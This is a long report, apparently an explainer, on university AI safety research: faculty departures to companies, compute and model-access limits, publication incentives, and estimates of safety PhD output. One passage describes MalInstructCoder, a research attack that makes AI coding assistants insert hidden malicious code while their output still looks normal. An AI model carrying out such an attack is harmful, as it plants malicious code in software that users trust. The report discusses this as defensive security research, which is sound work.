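Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that ideally, professors who move to companies learn things they could not have learned at a university, then come back and teach them to students. He doubts that this will continue. He expects most of his colleagues who went to AI companies on leave to stay there, because people who have had a company's resources will find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have little equipment.

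About 70 per cent of the AI researchers in the NBER study who left universities stayed in industry, so roughly 30 per cent had gone back within five years, which is more than Gonzalez's account might suggest. However, the 30 per cent may include many people who were never professors, such as postdocs who spent a year at a company before getting a university job. All of the researchers also left before 2021, when the gaps in pay and computing power between universities and companies were smaller.

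Professors on leave might be more likely to return than others who leave, since they have a job waiting for them and might be less committed to leaving. But universities can let leave last a long time. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, was still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins University in 2026, according to BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026). Leave that long is hard to tell apart from a departure, except that the university may find it harder to fill the post.

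Duvenaud's return shows that Gonzalez's cycle still works for some people in AI safety, but he came back before the sharp rise in departures that Gonzalez describes. The professors who left in 2026 will provide a much better test. If their leave lasts one or two years, most of them will have to decide by the end of 2028 whether to return. Almost no university can match the companies' salaries, but universities could make returning more attractive by keeping a professor's research group partly funded, or by sharing the post with the company from the start, as Oxford did with DeepMind.

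Contracts also affect what professors who return from companies can teach. They can usually teach doctoral students how to organise a large experiment or judge a model's behaviour, which would be very useful, but confidentiality agreements probably cover the details of unreleased models. Returning professors may therefore be better able to train research leads than to tell the public what happens inside a company.

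### Why some researchers stay

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) explain that they chose not to join an AI company because they fear society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what these companies build. Friends and colleagues of theirs had left posts at Stanford, the University of Texas, and elsewhere. The companies' own researchers use models months ahead of anything available to the public, so knowledge of the most advanced AI is increasingly concentrated inside a few firms.

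The same facts can also be a reason to join a company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who joined OpenAI in June 2026, argued that nobody can see the most advanced work without "going in", and that decisions made inside the companies will matter more than most people realise. His view matches the Lawfare article's on where the knowledge is, but differs on whether someone outside can still do useful work without it. For a safety professor, the answer probably depends on the research. A weakness found in a public model can be just as important as one found in an unreleased model, but it is very difficult for an outsider to study how a company makes its safety decisions.

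Casper is staying for the independence. He told Tiku that the prospect of a company job can narrow what academics study and recommend, even if they never take one. Speaking from his old office at MIT, he said most people on his floor had some thought of working at Anthropic someday. If he is right, counting departures misses some of the companies' influence on universities, because a professor who hopes to be hired may avoid research that would annoy a future employer.

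His public promise removes that temptation, but it could reduce his influence. A friend who works in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some connection to industry.

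## What safety research can a university group do without a frontier company's resources?

A university group can study the inner workings of AI models that are a few months behind the best, test many commercial models from the outside, and publish what it finds. It can't train a leading model and rarely gets to look inside one. Sceptics of academic safety research also complain that universities publish too slowly and reward small problems that make easy papers. The complaint about small problems is the hardest to answer. If the sceptics are right, able people may not want to become professors, and students may spend five years of training on problems that don't matter.

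### Too little computing

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and few academics have many of them. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no computing cluster, only a desktop with four GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) points out that 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for renting computing from cloud companies.

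The survey was small, spread by word of mouth and social media, and dates from April 2024. But a company that trains a model on 100,000 chips has 25,000 times as many as the typical respondent, so the gap would still be very large even if the survey's estimate were far off.

Four GPUs are more useful than that ratio suggests, because much safety research can be done on models that have already been trained. A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, usually take up two bytes of memory each. The table shows how many GPUs with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each a group needs just to load a model.

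| Parameters | Memory | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

A group with four such GPUs can therefore study a 70-billion-parameter model, with some memory left for the experiment, but not one with 405 billion. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) also puts the practical limit at about 70 billion. Above that size, researchers have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiment to the split model. Retraining a model takes much more memory than running it, so the size limit for retraining is lower.

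Shared machines raise these limits for some groups. Empire AI, the New York partnership that will supply the state's new safety research centre, started in 2024 with a system called Alpha. According to RPI's *Empire AI*, Alpha has 24 machines with eight GPUs each, or 192 in total. It has supported more than 130 projects. Running them all at once would leave each with one or two GPUs, but taking turns lets a project use far more for a short time.

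Alpha's $40 million successor, Beta, has 11 times its capacity for training models, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). That is equivalent to about 2,100 of Alpha's GPUs, or seven for each of the 300 or so projects already waiting in August. It is only about 2 per cent of the capacity a company used to train a leading model in 2025, and the waiting projects also cover medicine, climate and manufacturing. Only the partnership's ten member institutions and university systems share the machine, so a professor at Berkeley or MIT has to find computing capacity elsewhere.

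One alternative is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that gives researchers computing time. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer show that universities with the highest level of research activity supplied about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. This distribution helps most of the safety professors on public lists, but not a new one at a small college.

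The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that widening access to computing would help but was unlikely to narrow the divide in AI research and development by much. That seems right for training large models, but it is less clear whether more computing leads to better research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences, but it also cites a 2025 study that linked GPUs to publication and citations in work on large general-purpose models. Neither kind of study can count projects that groups never started because they had too few GPUs.

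### No view inside the strongest models

AI companies keep the parameters of their best models secret. A professor can pay to send such a model questions and read its answers, but can't see or change its internal calculations, which rules out most interpretability research on it. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, and that some think their work is less relevant without access. Some employees of these companies, however, reported having little more access than academics.

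The usual approach is to study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). A student can therefore study a model about as capable as the best closed models were a few months earlier. Results may not carry over to closed models, because each company trains its models differently and rarely explains how.

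Academics have often studied much weaker models than they had to. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open models were available for part of that time, so lack of access to companies' closed models can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that large models were too difficult to set up and run.

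Their answer was the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NSF funded with a $9 million grant to Northeastern University. David Bau, one of the professors on the supervisor list, is the paper's last author. NDIF keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs at the University of Illinois, so research groups don't each have to load their own copy, as they would on an ordinary supercomputer. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, marking which internal values to read or change. The software sends these instructions to NDIF in a small file, and NDIF carries them out while the model runs and returns only the requested values.

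NDIF's service is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The largest model listed on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. NDIF has therefore made model size much less of a problem, but a group that wants to study this autumn's best open model may still have to run it without NDIF.

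Companies have begun to restrict outside access to some of their strongest models. By June 2026 Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a similar scheme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic later reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK government institute that tests AI models (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If a government institute can't get access to a model, a professor can hardly plan a doctoral project that depends on it. The forum post *Model access for third parties* lists academic groups, including Stephen Casper's, among the outsiders affected by such decisions.

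Some professors get access to large computing clusters by working with a company. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, notes that joint projects and student internships can let researchers use company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. However, the researchers can't always publish or share the results, so they may give up one of the main advantages of being at a university.

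### What recent university projects needed

The NDIF paper, which appeared at a 2025 conference, includes a small experiment that shows what a group can do with one GPU. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model the words "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons, the small units that make up the network, to a high value. This reversed the meaning of the output, so the model could produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The model needs about 16 GB of memory, which even the college professor's desktop could supply if its cards are the usual 24 GB version. The experiment demonstrated the software and doesn't explain how models deceive people, but a student could use the same method to look for the parts of a model involved in deception. The student couldn't use it on ChatGPT or Claude, because only the companies that run them can change their neurons.

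Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette needed NAIRR's high-performance computers to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. The tool they built, MalInstructCoder, succeeded, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. A single working attack proves that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is in commercial assistants, because an outside group can't inspect the data that companies train them on.

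Other work needs no GPUs. In their 2025 paper on the gradual loss of human influence, Kulveit, Duvenaud, Krueger and their colleagues reason about institutions and incentives, which doesn't require access to any model. But their argument can't be tested quickly, and a computer science student who wrote only papers of this kind might find it hard to get a job in a computer science department.

A university group can't follow a leading model through its training to see when a dangerous tendency first appears, because companies don't release intermediate versions of their best models. It can do the same study on a smaller scale with open models, whose intermediate versions NDIF can load. A professor also can't test whether a safety method still works at the largest scale, so a company has to run that test or assume the method works.

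### Slow publication

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, said that somebody who expects AI to take off within two years would feel that "we can't be standing around writing".

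Hobbhahn objects to the wait for peer review, but preprints, which are papers posted online before review, mostly solve that problem. Nearly everyone in machine learning now posts them. The NDIF paper went online in July 2024 and appeared at a conference the following year, so other researchers could use it months before its formal publication. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts.

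Hilton's point is harder to answer because a preprint takes almost as long to write as a conference paper. Professors and students also can't skip conferences, because tenure committees and employers look for accepted papers. They have to keep up with the field through preprints and then spend more time satisfying reviewers. The reviews are not always worth that time. Reviewing is unpaid, and so many academics had used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, added a statement condemning the practice.

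On the other hand, a professor doesn't need a company's permission to publish an embarrassing result. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of papers said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, rather than whether it was correct. Another former researcher said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A three-month delay is worth accepting for a paper that a company would never have released.

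### Small, publishable problems

The strongest criticism of universities' incentives comes from a commenter called Simon in *The role of academia in AI Safety*. He argued that academics have to publish, so they study today's systems and choose pieces of the problem they can finish quickly, leaving the core difficulties of alignment untouched. He thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in ten.

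The post's author replied that science makes progress by asking for well-defined problems and concrete solutions. He accepted that some researchers would chase papers for their own sake, but thought this was better than having no way to measure progress. Another commenter, Steven, said that interpretability had been a fairly well-defined problem for two years, yet Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had done much of the best work on how networks compute their answers. The author answered that universities had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. These methods show which inputs affected an answer but not how the network computed it, so the two men were partly discussing different kinds of interpretability.

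So far the most capable AI systems have still been large neural networks, which weakens Simon's argument that very capable AI would differ so much from the systems that existed when he wrote that research on those systems would be of little use. Studying open models has also become more useful as the gap between them and closed models has narrowed. Simon's point about incentives still holds. Allen and Taufer, both professors, write that when promotion depends on grants, academics may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they consider most important. Grants are also getting harder to win. NSF funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26 per cent.

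Doctoral students need problems they can finish, because a student who spends five years on the core of alignment and solves nothing will have little to show an employer. The professor has to find small problems that are also steps towards a large one, which takes judgement about safety that many supervisors may lack. The post's author expected students to get better mentoring in academia than elsewhere, but mostly on irrelevant problems.

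### Leech's case for academia

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), by Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argues that universities were already contributing far more to safety than most people in the field thought. It compares safety researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, with all other academics in AI, whom Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000. The first group includes researchers at university centres such as Russell's. Most academics in the second group were not trying to make advanced AI safe, but some of their work might help anyway.

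To estimate how much, Leech used four shares:

- C, the share of AI work that makes systems more capable
- S, the share on the safety of present systems
- CS, the share of capabilities work that also helps present safety
- SL, the share of present safety work that also helps with advanced AI

The relevant share of all academic AI work is then:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80 per cent, S and CS are 5 per cent each, and SL is 10 per cent. SR is then 0.9 per cent, or 810 people in a field of 90,000. Leech assumed that work by people with other aims was 80 per cent less effective, so these 810 people would be equivalent to 162 dedicated safety researchers. That is similar to the roughly 110 researchers covered by a review of the field's 2019 output.

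A commenter called Buck thought that alignment needed focused attention and that research aimed at other problems would seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70 per cent of the work by value. With the invented figures above, that would make the other academics worth about 47 dedicated researchers instead of 162, a discount of 94 per cent instead of 80. Nobody could measure the discount, so the model was compatible with either man's view. Leech later wrote that he still thought his argument was sound, though he thought his numbers were wrong.

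The two also disagreed about supervision, which matters more for the supply of research leads. Leech saw universities' many senior people who could train juniors as a major advantage. Buck replied that senior people in other subjects wouldn't necessarily have anything useful to say about safety research. He had the impression that most academic safety researchers had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment.

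That was only an impression, and it is now six years old. At least 21 of the professors on the supervisor list seem to work mainly on safety, so a student who chooses carefully can avoid the problem. But the list also includes about 25 others who may fit Buck's description, and New York's new centre plans to rely on more than 80 scientists, mostly from neighbouring subjects. How useful they will be depends on how much general research skill carries over to alignment, which Leech called a possible crux. He had assumed that much of it does. It probably carries over better to testing and securing models than to deciding which long-term risks a student should study.

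### Why some safety researchers avoid academic venues

Many safety researchers outside universities and AI companies don't submit papers to academic conferences. In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger recounts asking some of them why. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concluded that funders should require work that outsiders can read. He also suspected that staying out of conferences was convenient for these researchers, because newcomers have to approach them to join in, and more experienced people are less likely to come along and show that their work is wrong.

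Several readers thought the simpler explanation was that papers take a lot of time. One said that aiming for a conference could halve some people's progress, or worse if it changed what they worked on. He expected good ideas to reach universities anyway, through people like Krueger who belong to both communities. Another reader replied that most of the benefit of a paper goes to people other than its author, so researchers who consider only their own progress will publish too little.

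Safety researchers who avoid academic conferences lose expert criticism. One commenter showed forum posts to people in machine learning, who said the ideas weren't tied closely enough to code and mathematics for them to judge. Natural language processing researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Avoiding conferences also makes it much harder to become a professor.

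Universities also lose, because their students hear late, or never, about problems that people outside have been thinking about for years, and their search committees see fewer candidates who know the subject well. Some of this is easy to fix. A researcher who doesn't want to deal with conference reviewers can still write a clear preprint that compares the work with earlier research, so that academics can read and cite it. A preprint won't count for much with a tenure committee, but most of the people Krueger talked to weren't trying to get tenure.

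## How many doctoral graduates can these groups produce each year?

The 58 professors on 80,000 Hours' list of AI safety supervisors could together probably produce about 28 doctoral graduates a year, perhaps half with a thesis on AI safety. The roughly 50 professors worldwide who work mainly on safety could produce about 25. Both figures depend heavily on how many students each professor supervises, and in US computing departments the average is about four. Professors have plenty of applicants but not enough time or money to take many more students, and leading US universities have cut doctoral admissions two years in a row.

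### The formula

Suppose a set of professors always has the same number of doctoral students, with a new one arriving whenever somebody graduates or drops out. Then:

graduates per year = N × s × c / T

N is the number of professors, s is the number of doctoral students each one supervises, c is the share of new students who finish, and T is the average number of years students stay, including those who drop out.

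For example, 58 professors with six students each would have 348 students. If students stay six years on average, 58 would leave each year and 58 new ones would replace them. If 80 per cent of each intake finishes, about 46 would graduate each year, including about 23 in safety if half of the graduates work on it.

The assumption that half of the students will write about safety is reasonable, because 21 to 30 of the 55 people on the list who can still admit students (38 to 55 per cent) seem to work mainly on safety. Some of their students will write about other topics, and some of the other professors' students will write about safety.

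### Replacing the guesses with data

Six students per professor is probably an overestimate. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports 19,052 doctoral students in 2025, and its *Faculty Demographics* reports 4,791 tenured and tenure-track professors in the same departments, or about four students per professor. Only 62 per cent of invited departments took part, but this affects a ratio less than it would a total.

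Safety professors may have somewhat larger groups than average, because many work at famous universities. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) cites an estimate that the most prestigious fifth of programmes had about half of all grant-funded computing graduate students in 2017. Those programmes also have more professors, so the difference in group size must be smaller than the difference in student numbers.

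The most direct check would be to count the students in each safety group, though a count from group websites could include students with two supervisors twice. The nearest substitute is the 2025 headcount of the field, in which 13 professors had groups averaging a little over seven full-time equivalents. Subtracting the professor and one or two postdocs or engineers leaves four or five students per group. The headcount mostly covered well-known groups, so four seems a fair figure for the whole list.

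The usual source for T is the US government's survey of new doctorate recipients. In 2024 the median computing graduate had taken 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The longer figure includes time that some students spent on a master's degree elsewhere before joining a doctoral group.

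The survey gives a median for graduates only, but the formula needs an average for all students. Dropouts lower that average, while very slow students raise it. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) found that about one graduate in ten had started graduate school more than 14 years earlier, probably with breaks or part-time study.

Dividing the number of students by the yearly intake gives another estimate of T. In 2025 there were 19,052 students and an intake of 3,140, which gives 6.1 years. The estimate for 2024 is 5.3 years because the intake was larger, based on Computing Research Association figures for departments that reported in both years. The survey's 5.7 years is midway between these estimates, so it is a reasonable value for T.

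### How many students finish?

The completion rate is much harder to estimate. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of US universities, followed students who started doctorates in the 1990s. Ten years after starting, 41.5 per cent of those in computing had finished and 51.4 per cent had left, half of them within the first two years. *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008), which covers the earlier starters, gives a completion rate of 41 per cent for computer science, the lowest of the science and engineering subjects shown, compared with 57 per cent for all fields and 64 per cent for engineering.

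There are several reasons to doubt that the completion rate is still so low. The computing data came from just 17 programmes, and the students were studying during the dot-com boom, when it was easy to leave for a well-paid job. When the study came out, Inside Higher Ed reported that dropout rates might already be falling outside the humanities. International students also finished more often than domestic ones, and they now make up well over half of US computer science doctoral students.

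Recent data are hard to reconcile with a completion rate of 41 per cent. In a fixed set of departments that the Computing Research Association follows, the number of computer science doctorates awarded was 11.1 per cent of the number of doctoral students in 2020 and 13.4 per cent in 2025. This ratio equals the completion rate, c, divided by the average number of years students stay enrolled, T. If T is 5.7 years, 63 to 77 per cent of students finish. If only 41 per cent finished, the average student would have to leave after three or four years, and students clearly stay longer.

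Seventy per cent is therefore a reasonable middle value. One small programme, the University of North Texas's *Computer Sci and Engineering-PHD*, reported that 65 per cent of the students who started in 2006–08 finished within ten years, but its yearly rate ranged from 44 to 80 per cent.

The estimate is inexact because departments have been growing and the graduates of 2025 come from the unusually large intakes of the early 2020s. The AI boom could also lead students to leave early, as the dot-com boom may have. The number of doctorates is at a record high, so if more students are leaving early, it doesn't yet show in the totals.

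| | Illustration | With measured values |
|---|---|---|
| Professors (N) | 58 | 58 |
| Students per professor (s) | 6 | 4 |
| Share who finish (c) | 80% | 70% |
| Average years enrolled (T) | 6 | 5.7 |
| Graduates per year | 46 | 28 |
| Safety graduates, if half work on safety | 23 | 14 |

The formula gives 28 doctorates a year, or 27 without the three people on the list who can no longer admit students. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, so 58 professors would produce about 26.

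Fourteen safety graduates a year is very few. The 38 people listed in the US would account for about 19 of the 28 graduates, which is less than 1 per cent of the 2,595 computing doctorates that US universities awarded in 2024. Only nine or ten of those 19 would have written on safety.

Even 14 may be more than these groups produce today. The formula assumes every group has reached its normal size, but a professor who started in 2023 is unlikely to have a first graduate before 2028. Many safety professors are still assistant professors, so the number of graduates should rise for several years even if universities hire nobody else.

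### Three- and four-year doctorates in Europe

European doctorates usually last three or four years, which lowers T. Ten people on the list now work at European universities. Together they would produce about five graduates a year at 5.7 years per doctorate, seven at four years, and just over nine at three years. The shorter doctorates would raise the total for the list from 28 graduates a year to between 31 and 33. The lower figure is more likely, because students on three-year programmes often need extra time.

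A shorter doctorate also suits the way funders pay for safety research, because a three-year grant can cover all or most of a European doctorate but only about half of an American one. However, the professor has to find new students more often. A professor with four students needs one new student every year if doctorates last four years, compared with about two every three years in the US.

European graduates have usually had less research training under one supervisor, although many already have a master's degree. Their numbers are therefore not evidence that Europe trains researchers almost twice as efficiently. A fourth or fifth year may be especially valuable for producing future research leads, because many students start to choose their own research problems then.

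### Which input matters most?

Raising any of N, s or c by a tenth raises the number of graduates by a tenth, so the practical importance of each input depends on how uncertain it is and how much anyone can change it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the measured values, which together give 28 graduates.

| Input | Low case | Graduates | High case | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
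| Professors | 21 | 10 | 103 | 51 |
| Students per professor | 2 | 14 | 8 | 57 |
| Average years enrolled | 7 | 23 | 4 | 41 |
| Share who finish | 41% | 17 | 80% | 33 |

The low case includes only professors on the supervisor list who passed the strictest check, and the high case includes everyone on either that list or the Future of Life Institute's. Nearly all of the 10 graduates in the low case would probably work on safety, but perhaps only half of the 51 in the high case would.

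The number of students per professor matters about as much as the number of professors, and a funder can change it faster. If every professor on the list supervised one more student, they would eventually produce seven more graduates a year in total. Getting the same increase by hiring would take about 14 new professors, more than the three big US hiring plans of 2026 seem likely to provide.

The completion rate matters less than it appears to in the table, because students who drop out early free their places for others. If only 41 per cent finished, the average stay would also be shorter, so the number of graduates would not fall all the way to 17. A student who leaves after five years is a much greater loss than one who leaves after one year, because by the fifth year the professor has spent most of the time and money that a doctorate takes.

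### What stops professors from taking more students?

A shortage of applicants is not the main problem. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academia has no shortage of students. When she was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, she was getting "an avalanche of emails" from people who wanted to be her doctoral students months before the deadline, according to an article in The Information that Michael Parekh quotes in his newsletter.

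Departments across all of computing received 47,267 doctoral applications in 2025, about 15 for each new student. That ratio overstates the competition because people apply to several universities. If everyone sent ten applications, there would be about 1.5 applicants for each new student, and some of them would not be good enough.

International applications may also be falling. Non-residents sent 77 per cent of computing applications in 2025. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026), an article on a partisan US blog, quotes figures showing that, across all subjects, international applications to doctoral programmes fell 21 per cent and domestic ones rose 3 per cent. If computing applications changed by the same percentages, there would still be nearly 40,000. The loss would matter more if it included many of the strongest candidates.

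The National Academies concluded that computing departments had not seen a decline in qualified applicants and would admit more students if they had the money and professors to train them. New undergraduate computing majors at doctoral universities more than doubled between 2013 and 2023, while computing doctorates rose by only about half. One explanation is that supervision time and research funding can't expand as quickly as lecture courses. Another is that most of the extra undergraduates wanted industry jobs and never considered a doctorate.

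Money directly limits the size of many groups. A student costs a US grant roughly $66,000 to $90,000 a year, so going from four students to six requires another $130,000 to $180,000 every year. The professor's time is harder to increase than funding. On the Iowa State figures, a professor could give four students at most a little over two hours a week each, or six students about an hour and a half each.

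Universities also limit how many students departments can admit. Doctoral admissions at 55 leading US universities fell by 15 per cent in autumn 2026, the second large fall in a row, according to the Association of American Universities. World Journal's *美研究型大學錄取博士生減少 科學界出現警訊*, which summarises a New York Times article, reports that MIT expected to take about 500 fewer graduate students, a drop of nearly 20 per cent, and that Caltech's graduate intake fell by 40 per cent. A Caltech dean blamed uncertainty about future funding rather than cuts already made. Universities may have to support a student for six years, so they have good reason to be cautious about admissions when they can't predict their income over the next two years.

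Harvard first planned to cut doctoral admissions in the sciences by 75 per cent, then reduced the cut to 50 per cent after professors objected and the government restored much of its research money, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard’s slashing of PhD numbers is long overdue*. A Harvard dean said that science departments considered graduate students essential to their research, especially for professors without tenure. Many AI safety professors don't have tenure yet. A new professor who can't admit students for two years loses much of the time before the tenure decision, even with a grant that could pay for the students.

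Five of the 58 people on the supervisor list are at Harvard or MIT. Nobody has published intake figures for safety groups, and a department with fewer places may protect a popular subject. If every group's intake fell by 15 per cent and stayed there, the number of graduates would fall from 28 to about 24 a year, but not until the early 2030s. This delay makes a fall in intake easy to miss. In departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025, the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8 per cent while the number of doctorates rose by 14.4 per cent.

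### Getting more graduates from the same professors

One way to produce more safety graduates without admitting more students is to persuade professors in other areas to supervise safety topics. The US and Canadian computing departments in the survey have about 19,000 doctoral students. If 1 per cent of them switched to a safety topic, about 23 of those 190 students would graduate each year, more than the 14 a year that the whole supervisor list seems likely to produce.

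These professors may not be able to tell which alignment questions are worth five years of a student's work, but co-supervision can help. The student's main adviser provides the money, the place in the department and most of the teaching, while a safety professor helps choose the problem and joins a meeting every few weeks. If each of the 58 professors took on one such student, they would add about seven safety graduates a year without having to fund anyone.

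Co-supervision works best when both advisers agree early about the purpose of the thesis. A security professor may want a new attack that will impress reviewers at a security conference, while the safety professor wants to know whether the attack matters for more capable systems. Without an agreement, the student ends up trying to do the work of two theses.

Student AI safety groups have already had to look for supervisors outside the field. Organisers at Georgia Tech found no professors there who were actively interested in the subject, although 80,000 Hours lists one, Faramarz Fekri. They sent students to SPAR, a programme that pairs them with outside mentors, but it quickly had more applicants than it could take. They then tried using Georgia Tech professors as mentors, with experienced group members managing the projects week to week. When they described the arrangement, they thought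 it was promising but too new to judge.

A similar group at the University of Chicago had used experienced organisers as project managers for longer and considered it a success. The group still usually needed an outside mentor, but not much of the mentor's time. Chicago also has three professors on the supervisor list, which may have made advice easier to find.

These projects were mostly for undergraduates, and both accounts come from people who ran the groups. A project that lasts a few months needs much less judgement than a doctorate, and the student can drop a bad idea without losing much. Still, the Chicago arrangement suggests that someone other than a professor can keep a project on schedule, which would leave the professor more time for decisions that need expert knowledge.

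Postdocs are the natural people to do this in a university group. They can check code, read early drafts and notice when a student is stuck, and the experience prepares them to run a group themselves. But the departments in the 2025 survey had only 532 postdocs, about one for every nine tenured or tenure-track professors. Russell's group at Berkeley, with five postdocs, is very unusual.

Good safety postdocs also come from the same small set of doctoral groups. Michael Cohen, for example, did his doctorate at Oxford with Michael Osborne, who is on the supervisor list, and then became a postdoc with Russell, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Postdocs leave after a year or two, so a doctoral student who relies on one for daily help may need to start again with a new one two or three times before finishing.

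Safety professors in less famous departments may have room for more students, since the National Academies noted that applicants often consider only the most prestigious universities. A funder could pay for students to work with these professors, and 80,000 Hours and similar organisations could do more to tell applicants about them. This would require no new professors and little new administration.

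### What larger groups cost students

Doubling every group on the list from four students to eight would eventually double the number of graduates to 57 a year, but each student would get half as much of the professor's time. If the extra graduates can write papers but can't choose a research direction, the number of doctorates will rise much faster than the supply of research leads.

Some large groups work well, especially when senior students help new ones. Learning to supervise is part of becoming a research lead, so a fourth-year student who spends an afternoon a week helping a first-year may benefit as much as the beginner. The risk of poor supervision is greatest in a new group that grows quickly, where only the professor has finished a doctorate.

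AI tools may take over some supervision work, such as correcting drafts and finding mistakes in code. They also make it harder for a busy supervisor to tell what a student can do alone. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) found AI-written text in 29 per cent of the US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and in none from before 2023. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

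Graduates who had used AI-generated text were less likely than others from the same programme and year to go into academic research. Students who already planned to leave for industry may have cared less about writing the thesis themselves, so this doesn't prove that AI made them worse researchers. But writing is one of the main ways students find out whether their argument makes sense. A supervisor with two hours a week for each student is much more likely to notice when it doesn't than one with eight students and an hour for each.

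## What do the graduates go on to do, and how many become research leads?

Most new AI doctorates in North America go to companies, and about a third take university jobs. The alumni list of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley includes 15 former doctoral students, and five of them clearly lead research today, three as professors. If every safety group did as well, the 50 or so professors who work mainly on AI safety would produce about eight future research leads a year. Two to five of each year's graduates would become professors, which may be barely enough to replace those who leave.

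### First jobs after an AI doctorate

In 2011, new AI PhD graduates in the US and Canada split almost evenly between industry and academia. By 2022, three and a half times as many went into industry as into academia, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). These figures come from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey. Academia's share had partly recovered by 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last row of the table comes directly from the Computing Research Association and covers doctorates in all areas of computing from US universities.

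| New doctorates | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| AI, 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| AI, 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |
| All computing, 2025 | 61.7% | 32.2% |

Universities hired 145 new AI PhDs in 2024, up from 79 in 2022, and Stanford HAI argues that this recovery challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. But company hiring didn't fall over the same period, going from 280 to 288. The recovery may also have ended, since academia's share of all new computing PhDs in a fixed set of departments fell from 40.1 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025. Data on first jobs also can't show whether established professors are leaving, which is what many people mean by a brain drain.

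Academia here includes postdocs, so most of these university jobs are not professorships. For 28 per cent of the US graduates of 2025, their departments did not know what kind of job they had taken. If all of them went to companies, industry's share would be 72 per cent instead of 62. Some departments also don't answer the survey, and the National Academies put its average response rate among US institutions at 73 per cent.

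A graduate's first job can also be misleading. Danqi Chen runs a language-model group at Princeton, and her page, *Danqi Chen*, lists two 2025 graduates who have jobs at companies but are due to become professors. Tianyu Gao works at Meta and is due to join the University of California, San Diego. Mengzhou Xia works at OpenAI and is due to join Carnegie Mellon. A survey that recorded only their current jobs would count both as having left academia, which would be wrong unless they decided to stay at those companies.

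### What became of the Berkeley students

National figures don't separate safety researchers from other AI graduates, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI publishes a list of its alumni with their current jobs. The list includes 15 former doctoral students of Russell or the centre's other professors.

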